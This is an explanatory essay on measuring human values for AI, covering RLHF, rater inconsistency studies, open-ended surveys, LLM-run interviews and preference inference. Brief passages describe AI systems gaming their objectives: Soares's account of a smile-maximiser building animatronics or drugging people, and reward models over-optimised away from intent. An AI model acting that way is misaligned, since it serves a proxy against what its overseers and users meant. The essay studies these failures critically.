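# Measuring human values for AI: surveys, brain imaging, and whose values are counted

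## What does it mean to measure human values for an AI?

Measuring human values for an AI means gathering evidence of what people care about and turning it into a target the AI can pursue. The evidence can come from surveys, from purchases and other choices, from side-by-side ratings of an AI's answers, from brain scans, or from a prediction of what people would want if they knew more. Researchers call the general approach value learning. The AI infers people's values from the evidence, and nobody writes them in by hand. Elicitation is any procedure that draws out the evidence, such as a questionnaire or a brain scan.

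Nobody has settled what a value is. Sotala argues in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners* that no satisfactory definition exists and that preference, the usual substitute, is inadequate. In *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2026) reviewed 172 papers on making AI systems act in line with human values. The papers' definitions of that goal varied widely and were often shallow, and some papers gave none. In practice, the method of measurement tends to determine the definition. If designers train a system on ratings, for example, "valuable" means whatever the raters rated highly.

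### Why designers infer values instead of listing them

The case for having an AI learn human values starts with the problem that listing them works badly. In *The Value Learning Problem*, Soares (2015) imagines a superintelligent system, one far more capable than any human, that is told to remove a patient's cancer cells without harming the patient. That instruction doesn't rule out stealing resources or kidnapping test subjects. Intelligence alone doesn't fix the problem, since a system can understand what its designers meant and still have no reason to act on it.

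Soares's other example is a real proposal. In 2001 the researcher Bill Hibbard suggested training a program to recognise happy faces and voices, then building an AI to bring about as many of them as possible. The cheapest way to a high score would be an enormous number of small animatronic figures with happy expressions. The goal contains no information about the size or moral worth of the smiling thing, so the system is free to set both to whatever raises the count. Patches don't help much. If the designers insist on real humans, the system can drug them; if they forbid drugs, it can stimulate the pleasure centres of the brain directly. It is still maximising the count. (Hibbard later accepted the criticism.)

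The same difficulty arises with much simpler machines. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, give the example of a robot that has to clean a table. Its goal must be a function of its sensor readings, and it isn't clear how to express "clean table" in those terms, though a person can recognise one at a glance. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, say that training on human feedback arose because people recognise acceptable behaviour far better than they can specify it. Soares compares this to finding cats in a video, where writing the rule by hand is close to hopeless but a program can learn it from labelled examples.

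A reader commenting on *What is ambitious value learning?*, an online essay on the topic, raised a good objection to this. Somebody still has to write the instruction to learn values from humans. The designer must specify what counts as a human and what to do when a person contradicts herself, and must choose among the many goals that fit the same behaviour. Soares's example supports the objection. Suppose the training data label happy people as good and suffering people as bad, but contain no animatronics. The system may well conclude that happy-looking shapes are good, which leaves the designers with the problem Hibbard started with. Value learning replaces one impossible specification with several smaller ones, which is progress, but designers still have to settle the smaller ones.

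### Narrow and ambitious value learning

How good those answers have to be depends on what the AI is for. *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning*, an essay in Arbital's online encyclopedia of AI alignment, separates two aims. A narrow value learner picks up the goals a person is currently pursuing, such as getting an appointment on Tuesday without inconveniencing anyone, or fixing one bug without introducing others. An ambitious value learner picks up her preferences about the very long run, well enough to carry on with her goals if she died tomorrow. At the limit, if humanity disappeared, it could rebuild the kind of civilisation people would want.

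The essay *What is narrow value learning?*, from the same series as *What is ambitious value learning?*, ranks systems by how wide a range of situations they handle sensibly. They range from a system that learns what food a person likes to one that learns her life goals and helps her reach them. Most existing work is near the narrow end.

The ambitious aim is hard because it requires answering questions that people have no answers to, such as how to weigh one's own welfare against a stranger's, which creatures matter, and how much the lives of people who may never exist count. An AI meant to do better than humans also needs an account of which human actions were mistakes, or it will copy the mistakes along with the values.

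Narrow learning avoids most of this, but it may avoid too much. A very capable machine could make long-term plans that no user would have thought of, and a record of a user's short-term goals gives little guidance on whether she would welcome them. Arbital's essay still defends the narrow approach, on the grounds that people have fairly clear wishes, such as staying in control of their AI systems and understanding better what they want, and that a machine could learn those and leave the deep questions to its users. This defence depends on the machine acquiring a robust concept of "control", which is much harder to learn than a simple concept such as a day of the week. Even so, the narrow approach tolerates error better, because a user can correct a scheduling assistant that misjudges her but may have no chance to correct a system with a fixed target for the whole future.

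### How reinforcement learning from human feedback works

The best-known method of value learning is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, which trains a model towards outputs that people choose or rate as better. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, credits it with making the success of ChatGPT possible. Christiano and colleagues had earlier scaled the idea up to modern neural networks, using Atari games and simulated robots. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023) describes their procedure as a loop of four phases:

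1. The system produces outputs. In the 2017 experiments these were video clips one or two seconds long. With a language model they are usually two answers to the same prompt.
2. A person compares them and picks the better one. The 2017 raters could also call a tie or decline to compare.
3. The designers fit a reward model, a function that gives every output a score, so that the scores predict the choices people made.
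4. The designers train the system to produce outputs that score highly. New outputs then go back to the raters.

The third step usually relies on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for turning pairwise contests into a scale. If the reward model gives outputs A and B the scores r_A and r_B, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r_B − r_A))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, then exp(1 − 2) is about 0.37, and the formula predicts that a rater will pick A with probability 1/1.37, or about 73%. Equal scores give 50%, and a gap of 3 gives about 95%. Christiano and colleagues liken this to chess ratings, where the difference between two players' points estimates the chance that one beats the other. To fit the scores, the designers work backwards from the raters' choices to the scores that make those choices most probable. If A won 73 of 100 comparisons with B, the best-fitting gap is about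 1.

The formula uses only the gap between the scores, so scores of 2 and 1 give the same prediction as 102 and 101. Comparisons alone therefore can't show whether both outputs were good or both were terrible. The same 73%, and so the same fitted gap, could also come from a hundred people who all waver between A and B, or from 73 people who firmly want A and 27 who firmly want B. According to Halpern and colleagues, standard practice assumes the first case by default, treating raters as interchangeable and their conflicts as noise around a shared judgment.

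The method worked well as engineering. Christiano and colleagues used about an hour of human feedback to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, which nobody had an obvious formula for. Across their experiments, raters took three to five seconds for the average comparison and judged less than 1% of what the system did.

RLHF is a limited measure of human values. Lambert describes the reward signal as at best a proxy, and a system that optimises it too hard drifts away from what people wanted, so designers usually add a penalty for straying far from the starting model. He also says RLHF's main effect is on style and on subtle preferences that are hard to quantify, so much of what a reward model captures is people's taste in answers. RLHF is also now only one of several training stages, alongside direct training on example answers and reinforcement learning on problems with checkable solutions.

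### What people say, choose, enjoy and would endorse

A person's choice between two chatbot answers is one kind of evidence of what they value. Other kinds can support a different conclusion, even about something as small as how they want to spend a free evening.

Suppose a man has his evenings free. If a survey asks how he would like to spend them, he says he would read a novel. Left alone with his phone, he chooses short videos until midnight. If someone tracked his mood, it would be best on the evenings when the neighbours talk him into a game of cards. And if he understood that lack of sleep was causing his headaches and short temper with his children, he would want to be in bed by ten. An AI in charge of his evenings could download the novel, queue another video, ring the neighbours or dim the lights, and its designers could defend any of these as serving his values.

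Each kind of evidence about people's values has a weakness. When asked, people may describe who they would like to be, and their answers also shift with the wording of the question. Their choices may come from habit. Measuring what they enjoy misses everything they care about beyond their own mood. Nobody can observe what they would endorse on reflection, since the reflection hasn't happened. RLHF comparisons fall somewhere between statements and choices, because raters pick an option but usually don't have to live with it.

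In *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, Baum (2020) gives a sharper example with two of the four. An environmentalist drives fast. A self-driving car that learns from her driving will go fast, while one that learns from her answers to a questionnaire will save energy. Both are easy to build, and either could be said to reflect her "true" view. The designer has to choose between them on ethical grounds, and this is often the choice the designer hoped to avoid by consulting people.

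Measured enjoyment is only sometimes a good guide to what a person values. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* considers a vegetarian who would find pepperoni pizza the tastiest, and counts serving it to him as a failure to help. But it treats measured enjoyment as a reasonable guide for someone whose preferences among three vegetarian toppings are circular. Whether enjoyment should override other evidence seems to depend on what is at stake for the person, which is also a fact about his values.

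Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, made the proposal that takes reflection furthest. His simplest example is a friend who asks for orange juice from the refrigerator. You find only lemonade and bring that, because you expect he would want it if he knew what you know. You have extrapolated his wish by adding a fact to your model of his mind, and acted on the result. Yudkowsky's extrapolation adds knowledge, more time with the arguments, and better self-understanding and self-control. Coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV, applies this to everybody. A superintelligence would do what currently existing people would want after such extrapolation, to the extent that most of them would want the same thing. It would protect humanity if nearly everyone would want humanity to survive, but would not choose people's pizza toppings if they would still disagree about them. Arbital presents CEV as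 an ideal for designers who can already align an AI with a very complicated target, and as a bad choice for anyone's first attempt. The lemonade case is easy because it involves one friend and one missing fact. LessWrong's article on extrapolated volition acknowledges that nobody can run the calculation for the full process.

### Four decisions that every scheme makes

RLHF and CEV look very different, but both require somebody to decide whose values count, how to measure them, whether to idealise the measured values, and how to combine the results. Baum names three of these decisions (standing, measurement and aggregation) and discusses idealisation under measurement. Idealisation is better treated as a separate decision, because a designer can use the same survey and act on either the raw answers or a corrected version of them.

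Baum's main claim is that designers cannot "let the AI figure it out", because any procedure for deciding whose values count needs participants from the start. His example is women's suffrage in the United States, where men first had to vote on whether women could vote. Consulting the public reduces how much designers impose their own views but never eliminates it.

The 2017 backflip experiment shows how easily decisions about measuring values can go unnoticed. Only the researchers' preferences counted, because they gave the feedback, and they gave it by comparing clips. Christiano and colleagues also idealised the answers slightly by assuming a 10% chance that a rater answers at random, which treats some answers as slips. They then pooled the comparisons and fitted a single set of scores. These choices raise little concern for a backflip, but a chatbot that discusses abortion and is trained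 with the same design inherits four ethical decisions that may never have looked like decisions. Kevin Baum and Slavkovik, in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, likewise observe that alignment methods tend to combine people's values implicitly or indirectly.

Each of these choices can have large consequences. On who counts, Baum gives the example of a self-driving car that learns its speed from its passengers, which leaves out everyone else who has to live with the pollution. One study he cites found that energy use per mile varied by 13% depending on how designers program such a car. The same question arises for children, animals and future generations, and CEV's "currently existing people" is one of many possible answers.

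A review of 41 studies of how heavily people discount the future found annual rates from −6%, which makes later gains worth more than present ones, to infinity, which makes later gains worth nothing. Some of the spread reflects what people were weighing, such as money or health, but much of it seems to come from the method of measurement. An AI could give the future great weight or none, depending on which study its designers happened to use.

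Baum isn't convinced that idealisation is safe, though few people would object to being better informed. The philosopher David Benatar, for example, thought very carefully about whether it is good to bring people into existence and concluded that having children is wrong, which implies that humanity should die out. Presumably he didn't want that before he took up the question. One case proves little about how reflection would change other people's values, and Baum grants that nobody knows whether such cases are typical. But they show that what people would want after thinking hard can differ from what is good for people.

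Measuring human values also requires combining what different people express. Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from the Twitter users who wrote to it, and it soon picked up obscenities from a small group who messaged it repeatedly. Many other people didn't want a foul-mouthed chatbot, but they had sent fewer messages, and Tay's design gave influence to each message rather than to each person.

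## Do people's answers show what they value?

Even if Tay's designers had counted each person once, they wouldn't have known whether the messages expressed anything their senders cared about. Some of the people who taught Tay obscenities were presumably just amusing themselves. RLHF raises the same doubt, though less obviously. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many of the ratings used to train AI systems aren't preferences, and that researchers should check whether they are before debating how to combine them.

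According to Ghafouri and colleagues, RLHF assumes that every rater has a preference about the output, that the rating task captures it, and that pooling many raters recovers the truth when they disagree. Researchers already debate pooling, but Ghafouri and colleagues question the first two assumptions. They accept that both hold for many ordinary tasks, such as choosing between a good answer and an obviously worse one. They expect problems with judgments about harm, political neutrality or emotional support, where a rater may never have thought about the matter before being asked.

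### What survey researchers already knew

Ghafouri and colleagues take most of their ideas from sixty years of research on surveys and decisions. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse compared the answers people gave to the same political questions months apart. On several issues the two sets of answers were so weakly related that many people might as well have answered at random. The usual explanation is that they had no opinion but answered anyway, to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant, and such answers are called non-attitudes. Later researchers found that people's answers change a lot when a survey adds a "don't know" option, which suggests that many had been guessing. Ghafouri and colleagues therefore recommend an "unsure" button for chatbot raters.

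A constructed preference is different, because the person does have reasons. The psychologist Paul Slovic argued in 1995 that people often don't have a finished ranking of options, and instead build a preference while answering, from whatever considerations seem relevant. In experiments from 1971, people chose one option over another and then put a higher price on the one they had rejected. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman found that people choose differently when told about a 90% survival rate than when told about a 10% mortality rate, though the two are the same fact.

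A rater may believe both that chatbots shouldn't lecture people and that they shouldn't encourage bad decisions. If she sees an answer that gently warns someone off a risky investment, she may score it high or low depending on which belief comes to mind first. Either score reflects something she believes. If she would approve of the answer three times out of four, Ghafouri and colleagues agree that she has a weak preference worth training on. But they object that a reward model can't distinguish her from someone who has no view, or from someone who reacts to a stray word in the question.

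### Four kinds of answer

Ghafouri and colleagues sort ratings into four categories by what produced them. Each example consists of two or three scores, on a 100-point scale, that one person gave the same chatbot reply at different times.

| Category | What produced the rating | Example | Recommended handling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The rater has no preference and answers because the task requires it | A standard reply to "Hello" scored 10, 50 and 100 | Exclude it or give it less weight |
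| Constructed preference | The rater builds a judgment from whatever stands out at the time | A noncommittal answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model scored 87 and 54 | Improve the question and interpret the answer with caution |
| Measurement artifact | The rater misreads the task, misuses the scale or isn't paying attention | A reply that merely repeats the user's message scored 91 and 50 | Fix the task or screen the raters |
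| Genuine preference | The rater has a real view, which may still be unsettled | A reply agreeing that no one who leads an insurrection can be a good person scored 63 and 85 | Train on it, and keep real disagreements between people |

One score can't show which category it belongs to. A 50 for a greeting could come from indifference, confusion or a firm belief that the greeting was mediocre. The remedy is to ask again under slightly different conditions and see whether the answer holds. For repeated items the calculation is simple:

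consistency = (repeated items scored within 15 points of the first score) / (all repeated items)

A rater who sees 20 items twice and stays within 15 points of her first score on 14 of them gets 14/20, or 0.7. When raters choose between two answers instead of scoring one, a rater who picks at random will agree with herself about half the time, so a result near 0.5 suggests that she has no preferences about those items.

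If designers repeat the same item later and a rater's score changes a lot, they should suspect a non-attitude. If the score changes when they reword the item but keep its meaning, they should suspect a constructed preference. Designers can swap the order of two answers to catch raters who settle for the first acceptable one. They can also compare a rater's scores on different items about the same value to see whether she has a coherent position on it.

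None of these tests detects when people interpret a question differently. Suppose two people rate how "helpful" an answer is, and one takes that to mean informative while the other takes it to mean comforting. Each could repeat their scores a month later, however the questions were worded or ordered. The designers would conclude that the two have reliable but conflicting preferences, even though they may want the same things from a chatbot and only understand the word differently. Psychologists say that a question has measurement invariance when it measures the same thing in every group of people who answer it. Questions about how "helpful" an answer is seem unlikely to have this property.

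Researchers need other methods to tell whether raters want different things or only understand the question differently. They can interview raters about how they understood the question. They can also look for groups that match on the rest of the questionnaire but split on one item, which suggests that the item means something different to each group. If two people want different things, a designer might give them different chatbots, but if they only disagree about a word, the designer should rewrite the question.

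### What the tests found

Ghafouri and colleagues tried their tests on two datasets. In PRISM, people from 75 countries held conversations with chatbots and scored the answers. *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) had 100 people rate the harmfulness of 150 requests that someone might make to an AI. The scale ran from 0, for a question about today's weather in Seattle, to 100, for a question about how to traffic children across borders. Few other datasets would have worked, because designers rarely have the same person rate the same thing twice.

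The first step was to find pairs of similar prompts that the same person had rated, and to count a pair as inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs (20%) were inconsistent, as were 240 of 673 (36%) in PluriHarms.

Both figures overstate the problem. In 70 of the 136 PRISM pairs, the prompts matched but the chatbot's answers didn't, and rating a good answer 80 and a bad one 40 isn't inconsistent. The 673 PluriHarms comparisons come from only seven pairs of requests, and Ghafouri and colleagues judged one request worse than the other in four of those pairs. By the classification in their appendix, raters scored the worse request more than 15 points higher in about 106 cases. These cases make up over 40% of the 240 "inconsistencies", even though the raters did what the researchers expected.

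The stricter tests are more convincing. In PRISM, Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in which one person gave clearly different scores to the same answer from the same model to the same prompt. The scores differed by 35 points on average. The researchers classified 25 of these cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as measurement artifacts and one as a genuine but unsettled view. This breakdown covers only inconsistent ratings, because they had already set the consistent ones aside.

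The sorting also depended on judging whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content. Nobody has strong feelings about "Hi there! How can I help you today?", so all 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and similar small talk were classed as non-attitudes, more or less by definition. Only four of the 44 cases involved contested values, and none of those four was a non-attitude, which is a problem for the argument. People seldom type the same contested question twice and get the same reply, so a search for exact repeats mostly finds small talk. The result is good evidence that people score small talk inconsistently, but weak evidence about how they judge answers on contested topics such as abortion.

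Some of the repeated small talk may deserve different scores. One person gave the same "You're welcome" 100 and then 50 after some advice. The researchers matched only the exchange, not the conversation before it, so the advice may have been better the first time.

PluriHarms tested rewording on judgments closer to those that matter for safety. In three of its seven pairs, the two requests asked for the same thing in different words. Raters stayed within 15 points of their first score in 71% of these comparisons and moved by more than 30 points in 17%. One rater gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring the alarms, but 0 to a request for a plan to raise the reactor's output by manipulating boron levels and suppressing the automatic shutdown. Changes of more than 30 points were more common for the two technical pairs (24% for the reactor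 and 22% for finding security flaws in an app) than for a harmless pair about the education of Goldman Sachs executives (5%).

One would expect that pattern if raters form judgments on the spot when the subject is unfamiliar. But the rater who gave the second reactor request a 0 may firmly oppose meltdowns and not know what boron does. He would then be mistaken about reactors, and his values could still be stable. Another limitation, which the paper acknowledges, is that a single researcher decided which requests were equivalent.

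Mistakes about reactors can't explain everything. In 8% of comparisons where one request was clearly worse, raters scored it more than 15 points lower than the milder one. One person gave 100 to a request for a description of children tormenting a stray cat, and 6 to a more graphic version that asked for the cat's injuries and decline. It's hard to imagine a set of values that would produce those scores. The rater may have misread the scale, in which case the scores don't reflect their values.

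### How much filtering changes

The paper's main result, according to its abstract, is that filtering out highly inconsistent raters flips the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts and shifts mean ratings by over 13 points on the 100-point scale. If that's right, designers who ignore inconsistency are training their models on the wrong answer for those prompts.

The appendix supports smaller numbers. The 13 points are the gap between the more consistent half of the raters, who found more harm, and the less consistent half. Dropping the less consistent half would raise the overall mean by about half that gap, or between six and seven points.

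Ghafouri and colleagues simulated panels of five raters and called a prompt harmful if most of the panel scored it above 50. Compared with panels drawn from everyone, panels from the consistent half reached a different verdict on 17 of the 150 prompts, and panels from the inconsistent half differed on 11. The 18.6% appears to be the sum of the two, 28 out of 150, but filtering out inconsistent raters changes only the first 17, or 11%. Some of those verdicts would probably change with any smaller pool of raters, because the prompts are close to the cutoff, but the simulation has no panels from a random half to help show how many.

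There is a deeper problem with how this part of the study measures inconsistency. It doesn't use repeated or reworded items. It groups the prompts by theme, such as privacy or child harm, and calculates a ratio for each rater:

inconsistency ratio = (variance of her scores within a theme) / (variance expected in a random set of her scores of the same size)

Variance measures how spread out scores are. If a rater's scores have a variance of 300 on privacy prompts and 600 in random sets of her scores, her ratio is 0.5, which Ghafouri and colleagues would take as a sign of stable preferences. A ratio near 1 means that her scores on a theme are about as spread out as her scores in random sets, which they read as a sign of weak or absent preferences.

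But Li and colleagues designed the prompts within each theme to differ in how harmful they are. They had a language model write 11 versions of each of 5,692 requests, ranging from harmless to plainly dangerous, and then chose 150, favoring the middle of the range. A rater who gives every privacy prompt about 80 and every financial prompt about 30 has a low ratio. Another rater might give a mild privacy question 10 and a request to stalk someone 95, and separate the financial prompts just as carefully. His ratio is close to 1 because the measure counts these distinctions as noise, even if he would give exactly the same scores next month.

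This could also explain why the "consistent" raters found more harm. Someone who reacts to the topic will give a high harm score to an innocent question on a frightening subject. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that unstable raters are more permissive, but their data fit equally well if permissive raters look more closely at what is being requested. Showing the same people the prompts again would settle the question.

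### Who gets filtered out

Dropping raters who really do contradict themselves may be a mistake, because the AI would then learn only from people with settled views and not from those who find the questions hard. Someone who can't decide whether a chatbot should help write a violent story may score the same request 40 one week and 65 the next. She may well be taking it more seriously than a rater who gives 90 to every request for a violent story.

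Ghafouri and colleagues partly agree. They would keep unsettled but genuine views, they say that constructed preferences carry some information, and they warn that strict cut-offs discard valid answers. Their simulation is cruder than this advice because it removes everyone whose answers are less consistent than the median, whatever the reason. They also leave open whether filtering or reweighting would produce a better reward model, which is what a designer would most want to know.

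One objection they answer is that statisticians already have models that let some raters be noisier than others. They reply that a person with no view and a person swayed by wording need different treatment, and that ordinary noise models work poorly when errors lean in one direction. The second point depends on the inconsistency ratio, so it's weaker than it looks. Another objection is that the raters were careless. They reply that inconsistency persists among people who pass attention checks, and that it varies with wording and content. This is some evidence against carelessness, but bored people would also be most careless with greetings.

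Filtering doesn't seem to remove some demographic groups much more than others. Ghafouri and colleagues tried to predict the inconsistency ratios of 97 PluriHarms raters from their race, gender, sexual orientation, age, education, income, politics, religion, social media use, experience of online abuse and psychological traits. None of these predicted the ratios well. Women had slightly higher ratios than men, but the difference wasn't statistically significant at the usual 5% level. A sample of 97 people is too small to rule out small effects or to show much about small minorities.

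The raters who are filtered out see less harm than those who stay. A designer could therefore filter the raters, confirm that the mix of ages, races and parties was unchanged, and still have removed many of the raters on one side of the argument about what an AI should refuse to do.

In the same analysis, differences between themes accounted for more than four times as much of the variation in inconsistency as differences between people. If the inconsistency comes mainly from certain themes, designers should rewrite the questions on those themes before they exclude respondents.

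Li and colleagues start from the opposite assumption and treat disagreement about harm as information about people. In their data, raters who were male, more educated or more liberal tended to give lower harm scores, and raters with more experience of online abuse gave higher ones. These traits explained only about 2% of the variation, or 7% once the researchers allowed for combinations of traits. But AI models predicted ratings significantly better when the researchers tailored them to individuals, which shouldn't happen if the ratings are mostly random. (A stable habit of scoring everything high would also help such a model, so this doesn't prove that the ratings express values.)

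Designers can test raters' consistency cheaply before choosing a side. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest showing each rater 5–8% of the items a second time, with at least 20 other items in between. In their example, 500 repeats add $250 to a $5,000 job. This would at least show whether a rater answers the same item the same way twice, without penalising anyone for distinguishing a mild request from a serious one.

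### Letting people answer in their own words

Repeated ratings still only cover the questions that designers thought to ask. Another approach is to let people say what they want. PRISM's questionnaire asked participants to imagine instructing an AI and to describe, in two to five sentences, how it should always behave. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) analysed all 1,500 answers, which averaged 40 words. To sort the answers, they adapted a list of 49 values that Shen, Knearem and colleagues (2024), in *A Framework of Fundamental Values for Human-AI Alignment*, had compiled from psychological theory and a review of alignment research.

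Truthfulness was the most common request, made by 49% of participants, and no other value reached a quarter. But these participants wanted different things. Some wanted the AI to set out every side and leave the conclusion to them, while others wanted expert consensus with reliable sources. A smaller group wanted claims that had been peer-reviewed or fact-checked. Some wanted unwelcome truths, and one asked the AI to "reject political correctness if it hinders knowledge". An AI will therefore disappoint some of the people who asked for truth whether it sticks to expert consensus or gives fringe views equal time.

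Consistency tests can't detect when people use the same word to mean different things. If all of these people had rated "truthfulness" on a scale of 1 to 100, they would have seemed to agree. Because they wrote their answers instead, some of the differences in meaning are visible, although most participants wrote only words like "factual" or "accurate" without explaining what they meant.

People disagreed about other requests. About 15% mentioned how human the AI should seem. Of those, 57% wanted it to seem more human, 33% wanted it to seem less human, and the rest were in between. One person wanted "a false compassion", while another found the idea creepy. About 11% mentioned guardrails, the limits on what an AI will say or do, and supporters outnumbered opponents by 65% to 23%. Many people also attached conditions, such as asking the AI never to sound human unless someone requests it. A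 rater who picks one of two answers cannot express such a condition.

Open answers also let people say nothing about matters on which they have no view, so they should produce fewer non-attitudes than compulsory ratings do. But omissions are hard to interpret. A person may leave out politeness because she doesn't care about it, or because chatbots are already polite and it didn't occur to her. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale call open answers "top of mind", and somebody who had just read a news story about chatbots inventing facts would probably have asked for accuracy. The wording of the question also influenced the answers. It invited people to describe different behaviour for "professional assistance vs. storytelling", and many did. Open answers are still constructed in Slovic's sense, but they depend less on the questionnaire and more on whatever the person has seen lately.

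Researchers also have to interpret 1,500 paragraphs. When a second person independently sorted a tenth of them, the two agreed at 0.49 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They differed particularly over what counted as a request for friendly helpfulness, so the word "helpful" was still causing disagreement, now among the researchers instead of the raters.

Men were about 12 percentage points less likely than others to ask for a friendly, caring AI, and people with graduate degrees were about 11 points more likely to ask for truthfulness. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale describe these comparisons as exploratory and warn that asking people directly might not show the same differences.

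They also checked what some participants did. In a random sample of 50 PRISM conversations, 12 contained factual claims by the chatbot, and nine of those had at least one error. Twice, the user picked the answer with the most mistakes. This doesn't show that people lie about wanting truth, because most people can't check what they read, though one user who knew a lot about Italian comics caught the chatbot inventing things. But training on users' choices, rather than on what they say they want, would reward the errors.

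### Interviews by a language model

An interviewer can ask what someone meant by an answer, which an open question doesn't allow. Human interviewers are expensive, so researchers have begun to use language models instead. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) introduced one such method, moral graph elicitation, in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* They tried it on 500 Americans, chosen to match the population in age, sex and political affiliation.

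They define a value as something a person pays attention to when making a choice and cares about for its own sake. If you're choosing a restaurant to reconnect with an old friend, you want it to be open and you want it to be a place where you can talk intimately. Only the second is a value, because being open matters merely as a means to having dinner. The procedure draws out values of this kind and then asks people to compare them:

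1. The participant picks one of three situations. In one, a Christian girl who is considering an abortion asks a chatbot what to do. In another, a parent asks how to make a 10-year-old do his homework. In the last, someone asks which weapons the rioters used on January 6th.
2. GPT-4, the language model that conducts the interview, asks what the chatbot should consider when it replies. If the participant offers a slogan or a rule, GPT-4 asks what good the rule protects, when the participant has lived by it, or whom they admire for doing so.
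3. GPT-4 writes a "values card", a title with a short list of the things this person pays attention to. The participant can edit it until satisfied.
4. The researchers merge duplicate cards. GPT-4 then writes short stories about fictional people who move from living by one card to living by another.
5. Each participant reads three stories and says whether the character became wiser. If a majority says yes, the researchers record the second value as wiser than the first for that kind of situation. The resulting map of values is the moral graph.

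The process took a median of 15 minutes, and 97% of participants ended up with a card. The final graph had 85 values and 100 links between them. About 89% of participants said the process represented them well. When the researchers showed people where their value had ended up, next to one that others had judged wiser and one that others had judged less wise, 89% thought its position was fair. Both figures are high for a study that included abortion. Participants also rated the process above one in which people vote on short statements about how an AI should behave.

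The cards improve on single words. Klingefjord and colleagues show that "honesty" can refer to several different values. For one person it means matching claims to the evidence, for another taking care that the listener isn't misled, and for a third speaking in a way that feels true to oneself. A questionnaire would have recorded all three simply as honesty. The interview may also reduce non-attitudes, because a person has to connect the value with choices and experiences, which is harder to improvise than a number on a scale.

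But GPT-4 can steer the answer, because it chooses the follow-up questions and writes the card, and people easily accept flattering summaries of themselves. Klingefjord and colleagues found that people who opened with ideological statements were just as likely as others to feel that the values on their cards expressed what they cared about. They took this as a sign that the method finds the values behind people's slogans. They may be right, but the result would be the same if GPT-4 wrote cards so agreeable that hardly anyone could object to them.

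Asking people to look behind their slogans can lose part of what they meant. A person who begins with "Abortion is murder" will face questions about the choices behind that statement. One conservative-leaning value in the study was about helping the girl find people in her life with more wisdom and experience. Both opponents and supporters of abortion could sincerely endorse that, which is why such values are easy to reconcile. But the person may have come to say that abortion kills a child, and the card doesn't record that claim. Klingefjord and colleagues hold that many conflicts over values are illusory and disappear once people look behind their slogans. Some surely do, but the conflict over abortion is a disagreement about what is right, and the method avoids it by recording something else.

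The stories are the weakest part. Klingefjord and colleagues instructed GPT-4 to present each change as a plausible gain in wisdom, because participants found it hard to compare two cards without that help. But a reader who has just followed a character through a convincing lesson will naturally say that the character learned something. The researchers accept that GPT-4's biases could shape the results and that nobody yet knows how far a persuasive story can sway people. They could test this by having GPT-4 write half of the stories in reverse, so that the character moves from the "wiser" value to the other one. If majorities approved of the change in both directions, the links in the graph would mostly reflect GPT-4's skill as a writer.

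Converse's test would be useful here too. Each participant went through the process only once, so we can't tell from the high satisfaction scores whether a second interview a few months later, perhaps with a different model asking the questions, would have produced the same card.

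## Why look inside the brain at all?

Even if a second interview produced the same card, the card would only record what someone said, and talking is a kind of behaviour, like buying or clicking. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that an observer can't infer what a person values from any amount of behaviour without also assuming something about how people make mistakes. The main theoretical reason to look inside the brain is that it might contain this missing information.

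### One choice, four explanations

Armstrong and Mindermann divide a person into two parts. A reward function scores outcomes by how much the person values them. A planner turns the scores into actions, and it includes all of the person's biases, false beliefs and lapses of memory. Observers see neither part. They see only the policy, which is what the person does in each situation:

policy = planner(reward function)

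An AI built to help someone needs to know her reward function, but that function is one of two unknowns, and the AI has only one known quantity to work from. It's like being told that two numbers multiply to 12 and having to name the first.

Here are four explanations of why the man chooses to watch short videos until midnight, with invented scores for how much he values the videos and a night's sleep.

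| Explanation | Videos | Sleep | How he decides | How an AI would help him |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect planner | 1 | 0 | Picks the higher score | Queue more videos |
| Perverse planner | −1 | 0 | Picks the lower score | Take away his phone |
| Indifferent planner | 0 | 0 | Watches videos whatever the scores are | Do anything, since nothing matters to him |
| Impulsive planner | 1 | 3 | Divides tomorrow's benefits by four, then picks the higher score | Get him to bed |

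The impulsive planner values sleep at 3 but counts it as only 0.75 late at night, so he chooses the videos. His friends would probably explain his behaviour in much the same way. The other explanations predict his behaviour just as well, even though they sound silly, and an AI would treat him very differently depending on which one it used.

Watching him for longer doesn't show what he values. If he deletes the app on Monday and reinstalls it on Tuesday, his friends will think he is struggling with a habit. But a perfect planner would do the same if he valued deleting apps on Mondays and installing them on Tuesdays. Armstrong and Mindermann show that the ambiguity remains even if the AI knows what the person would do in every possible situation. Their one-line proof is that, for any reward function, there is a planner that ignores it and still produces the observed behaviour.

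They also estimate how badly an AI could go wrong. Regret is the gap between what the AI achieves and the best it could have achieved, scored by the person's true reward function. Whatever the AI does, its regret would be at least half the maximum possible under some reward function that fits the person's behaviour.

### Why the simplest explanation may be wrong

When several theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given planner and reward function. By this measure, the silly explanations don't need longer programs than the sensible ones.

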